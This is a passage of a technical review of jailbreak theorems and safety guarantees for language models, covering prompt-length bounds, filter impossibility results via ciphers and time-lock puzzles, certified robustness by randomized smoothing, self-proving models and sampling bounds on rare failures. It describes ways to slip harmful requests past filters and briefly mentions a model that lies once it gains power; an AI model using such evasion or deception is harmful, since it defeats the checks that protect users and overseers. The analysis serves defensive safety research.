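The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so easier to bring out. If β rises fivefold, ln(1/α) must also rise about fivefold to keep the prompt from getting shorter. For example, an initial weight α of one in a hundred would have to fall to one in ten billion.

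Under a further assumption about how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence, most sufficiently long texts from the badly behaved component work as prompts. With the values estimated for agreeableness, just over five sentences are enough for a 90% chance of success. Anyone who has the component or a good stand-in can easily generate that much text. But an attacker who wants a synthesis route may have no text of the right kind, and the theorem doesn't limit how hard it could be to get.

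The experiments also don't show that the assumptions hold for dangerous knowledge. The score covers only the next sentence, which may be enough to detect rudeness, but a usable synthesis route needs many correct sentences in a row. The stand-in was a separate model, so the estimates of α and β are rough even for the two traits.

Chat models may also violate the second assumption, because their training text marks who is speaking. The well-behaved component can include conversations in which a user writes something harmful and the assistant refuses. Harmful sentences from a user are then about as likely under either component, so they provide little evidence for the badly behaved one, β is close to zero, and the formula gives an enormous prompt length. Government experts have needed hours to defeat recent safeguards. This could be because short prompts exist but are hard to find, or because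 the assumptions fail, and measurements of effort alone can't distinguish the two.

### Responses that training leaves possible

The *support* of a model is the set of responses with a probability above zero. Language models normally compute probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so every text is in the support, including every synthesis route. This means very little in practice, because a response with a probability of 10^−50 would almost certainly not appear even after a billion attempts a second for the age of the universe. A theorem about support is informative only if it also establishes how probable the harmful responses are, or how far a prompt can raise their probability.

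In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a geometric argument to try to show that harmful outputs remain reachable. They divide every prompt into a concept (its subject) and a query (how it asks about that subject). An attacker can change the query but not the concept. For one harmful concept, they list n possible responses, some harmful and some safe, and describe the model by the n probabilities it assigns to them. The model counts as jailbroken if, for some query, the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p. At p = 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts to get one harmful response.

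The result depends mainly on the assumptions that safety training leaves the harmful responses on the list and that an attacker can move the model's probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query. If the list is long and a large enough part of it is harmful, nearly all possible assignments of probabilities lie in the harmful zone or within ε of it. The attacker fails only if training has put the model in the small safe region more than ε from the harmful zone.

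The theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − r·v on the probability of a successful jailbreak. Here v is an upper estimate of the share of all possible assignments that lie in the unreachable safe region, and r is the largest factor by which training makes any assignment in that region more likely than it would be under a uniformly random choice. If v is one in a billion and r is 1,000, the probability that the model avoids a jailbreak is at most one in a million. But if r is a billion, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to make r large, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it has succeeded. Su and colleagues acknowledge this condition, though they call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

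The paper doesn't prove that the attacker can find a suitable query either. That ability is part of the assumption about ε, and the theorem doesn't bound the effort needed to find one. The paper also doesn't measure ε, r or v for a real model.

The paper gives a separate PAC-Bayes bound to support the claim that pretrained models imitate harmful text. The bound on a model's error for harmful prompts equals the bound on its overall error divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. Since error can never exceed 100%, if that share is 0.1%, the bound for harmful prompts is informative only when the overall bound is below 0.1%.

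### A change to safety training

Su and colleagues used this work to propose a change to safety training. Such training usually rewards preferred responses and penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, which keeps it useful. But for a harmful request, this penalty pulls the model towards a version that may still comply. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests only. They give the earlier version the request with an added instruction to follow ethical standards, so the penalty keeps the model close to safer responses.

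They tested this change with DPO, a standard training method. The table shows average attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench, first 100 requests | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
| After standard DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| After modified DPO | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

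Compared with standard DPO, the modified version lowered the success rate in all eleven types of test on HarmBench. On AdvBench, it lowered the rate in nine and made no difference in the other two. The modified model was slightly less helpful, which suggests a trade-off, but it still scored higher on helpfulness than the model before DPO.

These results are stronger evidence for the training method than for the theorem. Harmful responses remain possible under the modified method, because the earlier version still gives them a positive probability after the added instruction. The modified method makes them less likely, but an argument about whether they are possible doesn't measure that improvement.

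### A floor under the harm rate

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) considers safety training and filters together. It calls training *support-preserving* if every response that was possible beforehand remains possible afterwards. Its first theorem states that such training can't reduce a positive probability of harm to exactly zero. This is because the training multiplies the probability of each harmful response by a positive number, so the total probability of harm stays positive.

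They then add a filter that can query the model at most q times for each prompt. Their central proposition states that, for some positive number c that depends on q, the share of harmful outputs is at least c under every such filter. This is false as stated, because a filter that always returns the same refusal makes no queries and lets no harm through. The proposition would need a further requirement, for instance that the filter must usually let harmless responses pass. The supporting theorems, for which the paper gives only proof sketches, concern harmful features constructed to be hard to detect.

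In the experiments, the filters could use 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries. The simplest filter generates several answers and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. On Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion weights, its harm rate fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. For all nine combinations of model and filter in the paper's main table, the rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries, by two or three percentage points. Dutt and colleagues nevertheless interpret such results as a floor above zero.

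Harmful responses that are merely possible also don't explain rates of 9%. If each answer had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, the chance that 16 answers were all harmful would be about one in eight billion. The measured 12% must therefore come mostly from prompts that nearly always produced harmful answers, or from mistakes in the keyword scores. A better filter or more training might fix either problem. Keywords also determined the final harm labels, so the level of any floor is uncertain. Dutt and colleagues say their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

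### Filters and undecidable questions

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that language models read and write programs. A filter that perfectly separated malware from harmless code would have to determine whether any given program's behaviour is harmful, so it can't exist.

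Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are limited. It also rules out only filters that block all malware and nothing else. A filter that blocks every program it can't prove harmless lets no malware through, but it may also block a great many harmless programs.

Their second theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its output into any reversible code when instructed to, and that a harmful text is still harmful in code if the recipient can decode it. Some code turns a synthesis route into the sentence "Open a window." Without information about which codes the user can decode, a filter can't rule out that this sentence is an encoded synthesis route. The same holds for every other text, so the filter must permit all texts or none.

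But a code that turns a long synthesis route into "Open a window" needs a codebook that pairs the two, and whoever wrote the codebook already had the route. An attacker who doesn't know the answer in advance needs a general-purpose code, as Glukhov and colleagues recognise. Text in such a code often looks unlike an ordinary answer, and a filter could refuse text it can't read. The theorem therefore proves that a harmless-looking output could convey dangerous information to someone, but not that a person who lacks the information could get it this way. Glukhov and colleagues did not test whether deployed models can apply arbitrary codes reliably, and they note that models often make mistakes in arithmetic. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users.

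### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that a filter can be unable to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assume that the filter accepts innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that always refuses, and that it runs much faster than the model. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

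Their main theorem states that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there are a model and a second source of prompts such that the second source can make the model produce harmful outputs, and a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the two sources apart.

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long series of computing steps to solve. One proposed puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that there is no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. An innocent prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the proof uses these choices to encode a puzzle that hides an instruction. The choices look random to anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle. The model has enough time,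 so it recovers and follows the instruction.

Finding a harmful prompt takes little computation in this theorem, because the second source runs about as fast as the first. However, the theorem requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the result. Ball and colleagues built this model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Nobody has shown that a deployed model behaves this way. Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns a more plausible model, but the right prompt for it may be hard to find.

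Two variants cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key that the filter also knows. Another theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

A developer can also filter the response, which the main theorem doesn't address. Ball and colleagues prove that every model has a harmful counterpart whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, but they choose the definition of harm as part of the construction. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it would be for an expert reading a clearly written synthesis route. Their own example of less recognisable harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

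The theorems about prompts cover filters that can query the model but can't inspect its weights or activations. Anthropic's production system includes a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, so the theorems don't cover it. They matter more to a customer who has to guard a model supplied by someone they don't trust, because a malicious supplier could build the contrived model deliberately. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. In 2016 an attacker exploited one in programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, to steal over $60 million.

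### Claims that nobody can verify alignment

The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes five broader claims, which it calls "pillars of impossibility": safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to check, too hard to learn from data and too complicated to store, and training for capability works against safety.

The claim about checking rests on a standard kind of proof. Given a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, one can build a system that takes values for the variables as input and acts harmfully exactly when those values make the formula false. The system is then safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case of such a problem.

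The theorem proves that some systems are hard to check, but one that returns the same refusal to every request is easy to check. To apply the theorem to a real chatbot, someone would have to show that the chatbot resembles the hard cases, as with the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension. The theorem also doesn't produce a prompt that elicits harmful output or show that one exists for any deployed model.

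Yao extends the result to systems that may make a few errors, but only if the tolerated error rate is below roughly 2^−m, where m measures the system's complexity. The preprint states that an error rate of one in a billion is below this threshold for any sufficiently complex system. The formula implies the opposite, because the threshold shrinks as m grows. At m = 100, it is about 10^−30, far below one in a billion. Verifying an error rate of one in a billion would still take billions of tests, but this theorem doesn't show that doing so is computationally intractable.

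The safe settings of a network's weights can fill a region of positive size, because a network that refuses every request by a wide margin still refuses after a small change to its weights. This contradicts Yao's argument that safe settings have *measure zero*, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, so that a random choice would essentially never hit one. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold, which also fits the argument badly. That share is small, but developers don't choose weights at random, so it doesn't show that safe systems are too rare to find.

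The argument that a system needs millions of real examples to learn to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster is a fair warning about passively collected data. But developers also write examples of rare events, as OpenAI did for its biological and chemical safety training.

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a similar conclusion from the limits of testing. He compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity and then lies. Both pass every test that researchers can run before the second model gains power. Arvan argues that infinitely many harmful rules fit any finite set of tests, so nobody can know that a model has learned the right rule.

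Tests alone can't exclude every such rule, but the same reasoning applies to any prediction from past data, including that a bridge will still stand tomorrow. PAC guarantees can still limit the average error on inputs from the same source as that data, without identifying the rule a model has learned. They don't cover a model that changes its behaviour once it has power, because its situation then differs from the tests. The essay makes a good case that this kind of distribution shift matters. But it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such a model, and a harmful rule can fit the tests without a model having learned it.

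### The comparison with computer chips

A system can be verifiable even if it has too many possible inputs to test. People rely on computer chips, for example, though a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion per second. Engineers can instead use *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. A proof can cover every input without running them one by one. Intel turned to this method after a faulty division circuit led to a recall in 1994 that cost the company $475 million.

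This reply applies only partly to chatbots. Division has a short, exact definition, while experts can disagree about which chemistry answers are harmful. Engineers also design a circuit from parts with known functions, but a language model's weights come from training, and researchers understand only some of what those weights do.

A chip that hasn't been proven correct is reliable only if its errors are rare in normal use. Suppose a division circuit gives the wrong answer for one pair of numbers in ten billion. Someone using a spreadsheet will probably never notice, but an opponent who knows a faulty pair and profits from the error can trigger it every time. Chatbots face such opponents, so a low average error rate is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a chip.

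Yao also argues for studying the worst case because a highly capable AI system may itself search for inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a particular system, but the theorem about checking concerns the worst system anyone could build. Attackers choose the prompts but not the model, and developers can favour designs that are easier to verify. One of the three options Yao describes for the field is to limit what AI systems can do so that checking them stays feasible.

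## Guarantees that hold for every input

No filter can separate all malware from harmless code, but a developer can sometimes prove that no input will cause a certain failure in one system. With *randomized smoothing*, the developer takes a harmful prompt that a safety classifier catches and proves that the classifier will still catch it after any change to a few of its words. Another method requires a model to give a proof of each answer, which a simple program then checks. This method covers every prompt, but only for tasks where a program can check the answer.

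Tests alone can't establish a guarantee for every input, because a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-2-7B with 20 extra tokens chosen by an automated search. As a defence, they added a safety reminder to every prompt. The model refused all 50 harmful requests when the search had targeted the model without the reminder, but none when the search targeted the model with it.

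### Voting on damaged copies

Suppose a program makes many copies of a request and, in each copy, blanks out each word independently with probability 10%. (Real systems blank out tokens instead of words.) A safety classifier reads every copy, and the product refuses the request if the share flagged as harmful exceeds some threshold.

Suppose the classifier flags 99.5% of the copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces two words. In 1% of the copies (10% of 10%), the blanks cover both replaced words, so these copies are identical to copies of the original. In the other 99%, at least one new word is visible, and the classifier may be wrong about all of them. But it missed only 0.5% of the original's copies, so even if all those misses fall within the 1% where both words are blank, it still flags the other half of that 1%, which is 0.5% of all copies.

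In general, if the classifier flags a share p of the original's copies, the blanking rate is β and the attacker replaces d words, then it flags at least

p − (1 − β^d)

of the altered request's copies.

| Words replaced | Copies in which blanks cover all of them | Copies the classifier still flags, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0% |

This holds for any choice of words and replacements, even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights, as long as the program picks the blanks after the prompt arrives. The *certified radius* is the largest number of replacements after which the product is still guaranteed to refuse. The radius here is two with a threshold of 0.1% of copies, but zero with a majority vote, because one replacement lowers the guaranteed share to 9.5%.

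Raising the blanking rate to 90% would help only if the classifier could still flag nearly all the copies. If it flagged 95% of the original's copies, it would keep its majority after five replacements, but it has no realistic chance of doing so for a twelve-word request. At that rate, 28% of the copies would be entirely blank, and the classifier can't flag those without also flagging the blank copies of harmless requests. Most of the other copies would show only one or two words.

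### The worst classifier that fits the evidence

Chen and colleagues derive similar bounds for other kinds of random change by solving a *knapsack problem*. The items are all the damaged texts that could result. An item's weight is the probability that the original request turns into that text, and its value is the probability that the altered request does. The developer knows only p, so the bound must hold for every classifier that flags texts with a total weight of p. The worst of these classifiers flags the texts with the lowest total value, which can be found by taking texts in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first.

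In the example with two replaced words, texts that show at least one of the original two words have a value of zero because the altered request can't produce them, and their total weight is 99%. In the remaining texts both words are blank, so value and weight are equal. To reach a total weight of 99.5%, the worst classifier takes all of the first group, which adds no value, and then 0.5% from the second, so the result is 0.5%, as before.

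The bound also can't be improved without more information about the classifier, because a classifier that behaved this way would be consistent with everything the developer has measured. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the flagged share for several reference prompts instead of one, though this may make the problem much harder to solve.

The same method works when the program replaces words with random ones instead of blanking them out. For the same p, rate and threshold, the radius is at least as large as with blanking, unless the rate is extremely high. With a realistic vocabulary, the two radii are nearly equal.

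### Certified radii in practice

Chen and colleagues prompted four language models to act as safety classifiers and certified them on 50 harmful requests, using copies of each request damaged at a rate of 10%. Because damaged text confuses many classifiers, another model repaired each copy first. When the damage consisted of blanks, the average certified radius ranged from 1.00 tokens for Vicuna-7B to 2.00 for GPT-4o. With random replacements, it ranged from 1.02 to 2.02.

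Even these radii required a threshold of 0.0046%, so the product refuses a request if more than about one in 22,000 copies looks harmful. Across three of the classifiers, the average radius with blanks was 1.64 at this threshold, 0.89 at 1%, and zero at 10%.

A threshold this low could cause many over-refusals. A student might ask, "How do I avoid making chlorine gas?" In 10% of the copies, the word "avoid" is blank. If the classifier flags just one in 2,000 of those copies, the product refuses to answer. The researchers chose the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts, for which the classifier should flag no copies at all, and they caution that this gives no independent estimate of the false-positive rate. Questions near the border between permitted and forbidden chemistry are a harder test.

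Measuring such a small share also takes many copies. If one in 22,000 copies looks harmful, the product must check about 65,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The researchers used a million copies of each request for the certificates, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

More blanks didn't help here either. As the blanking rate rose from 10% to 50% and then 90%, the average radius for Llama-3-8B fell from 1.82 to 0.94 and then 0.12, because the classifier recognised fewer of the damaged copies.

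### Limits set by meaning

A small radius partly reflects the requests themselves, not just a weakness of the method. If two words, such as an action and its target, carry a request's harmful meaning, replacing both can make the request harmless. A classifier that judges meaning correctly should then change its decision, so its radius can't exceed one. When Chen and colleagues marked the critical tokens in their 50 requests by hand, the average limit was 2.12, only slightly above the radius for GPT-4o.

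A radius above this limit can be a bad sign. When GPT-4o repaired the blanked copies for the Llama-3-8B classifier, the average radius rose to 2.76. The researchers explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even after the critical words are removed. The product may then refuse requests that are no longer harmful.

Random blanks impose a second limit. At a rate of 10%, they cover both critical words in 1% of copies, and a classifier that uses only the visible words can't flag those copies. So p is at most 99%, and the guarantee after two replacements is 99% − 99% = 0. This limit matters more for long prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the limit from meaning rose to 14.6 tokens. But with random replacements at a rate of 25%, even an ideal classifier could reach only about 8 tokens, and the real one reached 6.62. Blanking out unimportant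 words more often than critical ones might help, but nobody has found a practical way to certify that.

### Why paraphrases are not covered

The radius counts changed positions in the text, but an attacker cares only about meaning. "Give me a synthesis route for the poison" and "For the poison, give me a synthesis route" contain the same eight words, but every position holds a different word, so the change counts as eight replacements. At a blanking rate of 10%, the guarantee would cover this change only if the classifier flagged more than 99.999999% of the original's copies. If even two words are critical, the classifier cannot reach that threshold, because both are blanked in 1% of the copies.

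The certificates by Chen and colleagues don't cover insertions, deletions or long attacks written in natural language. Adding "please" at the start of a prompt, for example, is an insertion that shifts every later word by one position. The jailbreaks described earlier, such as fictional stories, ciphers and prompts full of examples, change far more than two tokens.

In a separate test, the researchers damaged and repaired each prompt, then passed it straight to the model. Vicuna-7B refused 86–98% of harmful requests under five automated attacks. The defence didn't extend to a sixth attack, which puts examples of harmful compliance in the prompt. Refusals fell from 66% without the defence to 30% with blanks and 16% with random replacements. The researchers counted refusal phrases, so some responses without one may have been useless to an attacker.

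Many automated attacks only append text, and robustness to these is easier to certify. If the program leaves the first ten tokens alone and blanks out 25% of the rest, including some padding, the average radius for Llama-3-8B is 6.57 replacements. If it blanks out all of the rest, the radius is infinite, because the classifier reads nothing after the tenth token. But an attacker can then put a harmful request after ten harmless tokens, and the classifier will miss it. The certificate is still valid, because it covers only changes to requests that the classifier already catches.

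### Answers that come with a proof

A guarantee can also be independent of any starting prompt. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, study *self-proving models*. (The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.) Such a model gives an answer and then tries to convince a *verifier*, a fast program written by hand, that the answer is correct. The verifier must have two properties:

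- *Completeness*: for every question, there is a way to convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- *Soundness*: for every question and every wrong answer, no attempt to convince the verifier succeeds with probability above a small number s.

Their experiments use the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, a model might answer 6 and give −1 and 3 as its proof. The verifier can check that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, it could not have found a proof, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. In this case, s is zero.

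Other verifiers ask the model several questions, chosen partly at random, and have some chance of accepting a wrong answer. Repeating the check makes this chance small. A chance of at most one half falls to at most one in 1,024 after ten independent repetitions.

Soundness holds against any opponent, including one with unlimited computing power who has read the verifier's code. A jailbreak that took complete control of the model still couldn't make the verifier accept a wrong divisor. It could only stop the model from producing a valid proof, leaving the user without an answer.

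The model itself performs well only on average. Amit and colleagues define its *verifiability* as the share of random questions for which it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. If users start to ask different questions, this share may fall, perhaps to zero, but wrong answers are no more likely to pass. The same distribution shift can void a certificate that bounds average error.

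### Teaching a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of successful proofs. A developer can produce these by running a conventional program that solves the problem, or by choosing a solution and then constructing a question to match. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so the researchers began with transcript learning.

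They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure for finding the greatest common divisor. Training on them helped more than verifier feedback and took 100,000 iterations instead of four million. The model also proved its answers for some pairs that need more steps than its training examples had shown, so it wasn't just repeating the steps it had seen.

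The model trained on answers alone was the most accurate, but a user can't tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. With the model in the last row, a user gets an answer for 96% of pairs, and all of those answers are correct. The verifier rejects the 1.4% of answers that are wrong. It also rejects 2.6% that are right but come with a faulty proof, which resembles over-refusal.

A theorem also shows that transcript learning produces a self-proving model, with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. It assumes that the training objective has a simple shape, which is generally not true for neural networks. But soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds even if training goes badly.

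These experiments cover one arithmetic task, and current methods need a separate model for each task. The results are evidence that a network can learn to produce proofs, but not that a general chatbot could prove most of what it writes.

### What a verifier of safe responses would have to check

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including problems far harder than finding common divisors. The main obstacle to verifying refusals is that someone has to define exactly what counts as a correct response before anyone can write a verifier.

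*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) argues that language models can't meet its standard for bounded error because they are open-ended systems without a fixed criterion of correctness. This claim about the models is too broad, since the transformer that computed divisors had such a criterion. The lack of a fixed criterion better describes the task of responding safely.

A sound verifier for "this response is safe" would have to reject every unsafe response. For a chemistry answer, it would need to determine whether the text gives this reader a dangerous ability they lacked, and whether the reader is a student or someone who intends to poison people. It would also have to detect a synthesis route hidden in code, or one that is complete only when the answer is combined with earlier ones. Some of this information isn't in the text. A short proof can show that a number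 is a common divisor, but nobody knows what a short proof of harmlessness would look like.

A developer could use a language model as the verifier instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that such a verifier may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones when it is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. People have limits as verifiers too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much work on verifying model outputs assumes that the verifier judges correctly.

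If the judge can make mistakes, the guarantee no longer holds for every input, even with a certified bound on the judge's average error. Training against the judge could make matters worse, because the model would receive the same reward for exploiting the judge's mistakes as for responding safely.

Some sound verifiers for safety are easy to write, but they accept very little. One accepts only a fixed refusal. A more useful one, for the homework app, would accept only passages copied word for word from an approved textbook, so no jailbreak could make the app display anything else. People would still have to judge whether the book is safe, but they could do so once, in advance. However, the app could never reword a confusing explanation for the student.

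### Rules that a program can check

Many narrower properties have exact definitions, especially when a model acts through tools, such as a search function or an email program. Suppose the homework app can also look up a student's marks and message teachers.

| Property | What the verifier checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The response has the required fields, stays below a maximum length and contains no links | A permitted field contains dangerous instructions |
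| Permitted tool calls | The tool is on a list, and its inputs are within set limits | The model uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose |
| Access rights | The marks belong to the student who is logged in | Someone else has the student's password |

The verifier can decide each case directly, so these checks don't need a proof from the model. They must run outside the model, in software that the model can't change. An instruction in the system prompt to look up only the current student's marks doesn't guarantee that restriction, because a jailbreak may override it. If the database itself rejects all other lookups, the restriction holds for any prompt.

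A rule can also cover a sequence of actions. The model is allowed to look up marks and to send messages, but by doing both it could reveal a student's marks to the wrong teacher. The verifier could keep a record of each session and, once the model has read a student's marks, block messages to everyone except that student's teachers. This rule would also block some harmless messages, such as a question to the librarian. To allow them, the verifier would have to determine whether a message reveals the marks, which the model could express in many ways.

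## Bounds on rare failures from repeated sampling

When no program can check every response for harm, a developer can sample responses at random, have someone judge them, and calculate how common failures could be. The calculation requires no assumption about how the model learned, and it can apply to a complete product, including its classifiers and system prompt. It does require the samples to be independent and to come from the same source as the responses the guarantee covers.

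### What a clean sample shows

If a product fails on a share p of its responses, n independent responses are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a developer checks 3,000 responses and finds no failure. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce such a clean sample just under 5% of the time, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.0497. The highest rate that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

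p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. By this formula, a limit of 0.01% needs about 30,000 clean responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. The formula supports this at the lower end, since a limit of 10^−9 would need 3 billion clean responses.

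Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. Their upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and their lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that number or more.

| Failures in 3,000 responses | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.16% |
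| 5 | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own. To have 95% confidence in both at once, the developer allows each limit a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%, and a sample with no failures then gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

The developer also has to fix the number of responses in advance and report the result whatever it is. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about one in twenty batches of 3,000 responses will have no failures, so a developer who discards every batch with a failure will need about twenty batches on average to get one without any.

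A sample with no failures also can't show whether a change to the model helped. If a developer trains a model to make a rare failure rarer, the old and new versions may both produce no failures in the same test. In the example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), measuring both rates directly would take a few hundred thousand responses. The paper proposes reversing the training's effect on the model's next-token scores until the failure is common, measuring the failure rate at that point, and extrapolating back along a straight line in the logarithms of the rates. The result is an estimate, because the relationship isn't guaranteed to stay linear.

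### One prompt or many

What 3,000 clean responses show depends on how the developer chose the prompts. If all of them answer the question about bleach and acidic cleaner, the 0.1% limit applies only to that exact wording. If each answers a different question, drawn at random from those that students send, the limit applies to the average over students' questions. Even then, if one question in 2,000 always gets a harmful answer, a random sample of 3,000 questions has a 22% chance of including none of them.

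Sampling 100 answers to each of 30 questions gives weaker evidence about rare failures than sampling one answer to each of 3,000 questions. If 2% of questions always get a harmful answer, a random set of 30 questions will include none of them 55% of the time. All 3,000 answers could then be harmless even though the failure rate is twenty times the supposed limit of 0.1%.

If harm builds up over several turns, the developer has to sample whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies risk in this setting. For single prompts, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures risk by the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. That number can exceed any practical sample size, so the paper estimates it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics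 for waiting times that researchers only partly observe.

### Searching for harmful branches

For a single prompt, repeated sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of failure until a failure appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can prove a positive lower bound much sooner.

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate exactly. A judge labels partial responses, and the method assumes that a harmful one stays harmful whatever follows. So if a harmful opening has a probability of one in a million, at least one response in a million is harmful. The probabilities of separate harmful branches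 add up, and exploring more of the tree can only increase the total. Given the judge's labels, this total is a certain lower limit on the probability of a harmful response, so it needs no confidence level.

The full tree is far too large to explore, so the search explores promising branches first. Nazeri and colleagues had an unrestricted model write 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the harmful direction, much as Aziz and colleagues did with prompts. The search repeatedly extends the partial response that scores best on a combination of its probability and its similarity to this direction, considering only the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. Half the computing budget goes to this step, and the other half to completing promising responses with the most probable tokens. If the harmful direction is inaccurate,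 the search finds fewer harmful branches, and the lower limit is smaller but still true.

The researchers ran seven experiments on three open models, each with one fixed prompt and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows four of these experiments at the same settings, with two-sided 95% limits from ordinary sampling.

| Request | Model | Limits from sampling | Lower limit from the search |
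|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, supposedly for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0–26.4% | 2.3 × 10^−14 |
| Ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0–5.2% | 4.3 × 10^−7 |
| Methods of robbing a bank | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4–20.7% | 4.2 × 10^−9 |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6–16.1% | 5.2 × 10^−16 |

In the first two rows, sampling found no failures, but the search proved they are possible. Language models give every text a positive probability, so the size of the search's lower limit on the failure probability matters more than the fact that it is above zero. If 100 million people sent the second prompt, the expected number of harmful answers would be at least 43, while the limit in the first row is too small to matter in practice. In the last two rows, failures were common enough for sampling to find them, and sampling gave lower limits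 millions of times higher than the search did.

The 1,000-token budget was also very small. The sampling limits imply that it allowed only about 12 answers from Phi-4 and 70 from Llama 3.2 3B. With 3,000 clean answers, the upper limit in the second row would be about 0.12% instead of 5.2%, still almost 3,000 times the lower limit.

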